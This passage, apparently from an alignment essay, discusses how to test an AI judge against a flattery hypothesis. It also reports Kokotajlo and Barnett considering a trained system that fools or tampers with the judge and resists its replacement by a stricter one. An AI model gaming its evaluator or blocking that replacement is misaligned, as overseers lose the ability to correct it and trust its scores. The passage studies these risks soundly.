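A developer can keep the judge open to correction by deciding in advance what would count against it. If flattery explains the 70% rejection rate, fewer raters should reject the judge's verdicts after an independent source gives them the facts and the case for each side. A fall to 20% would support the judge, while a fall to only 65% would suggest that it had misunderstood what the raters want. If the developer didn't set this test in advance, they could always attribute the remaining rejections to a deeper bias.

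People also need to be able to act on what they find, which may become harder once another system has learned from the judge. Daniel Kokotajlo asked Barnett what such a system would be trying to achieve. It might pursue high scores from the judge, high scores from the judge as it would be if nobody had tampered with it, or outcomes that are good for people. These goals could lead to the same behavior until the system found a way to fool the judge or interfere with it. A system that pursued high scores from the current judge would also have a reason to stop people from replacing that judge with a stricter one.
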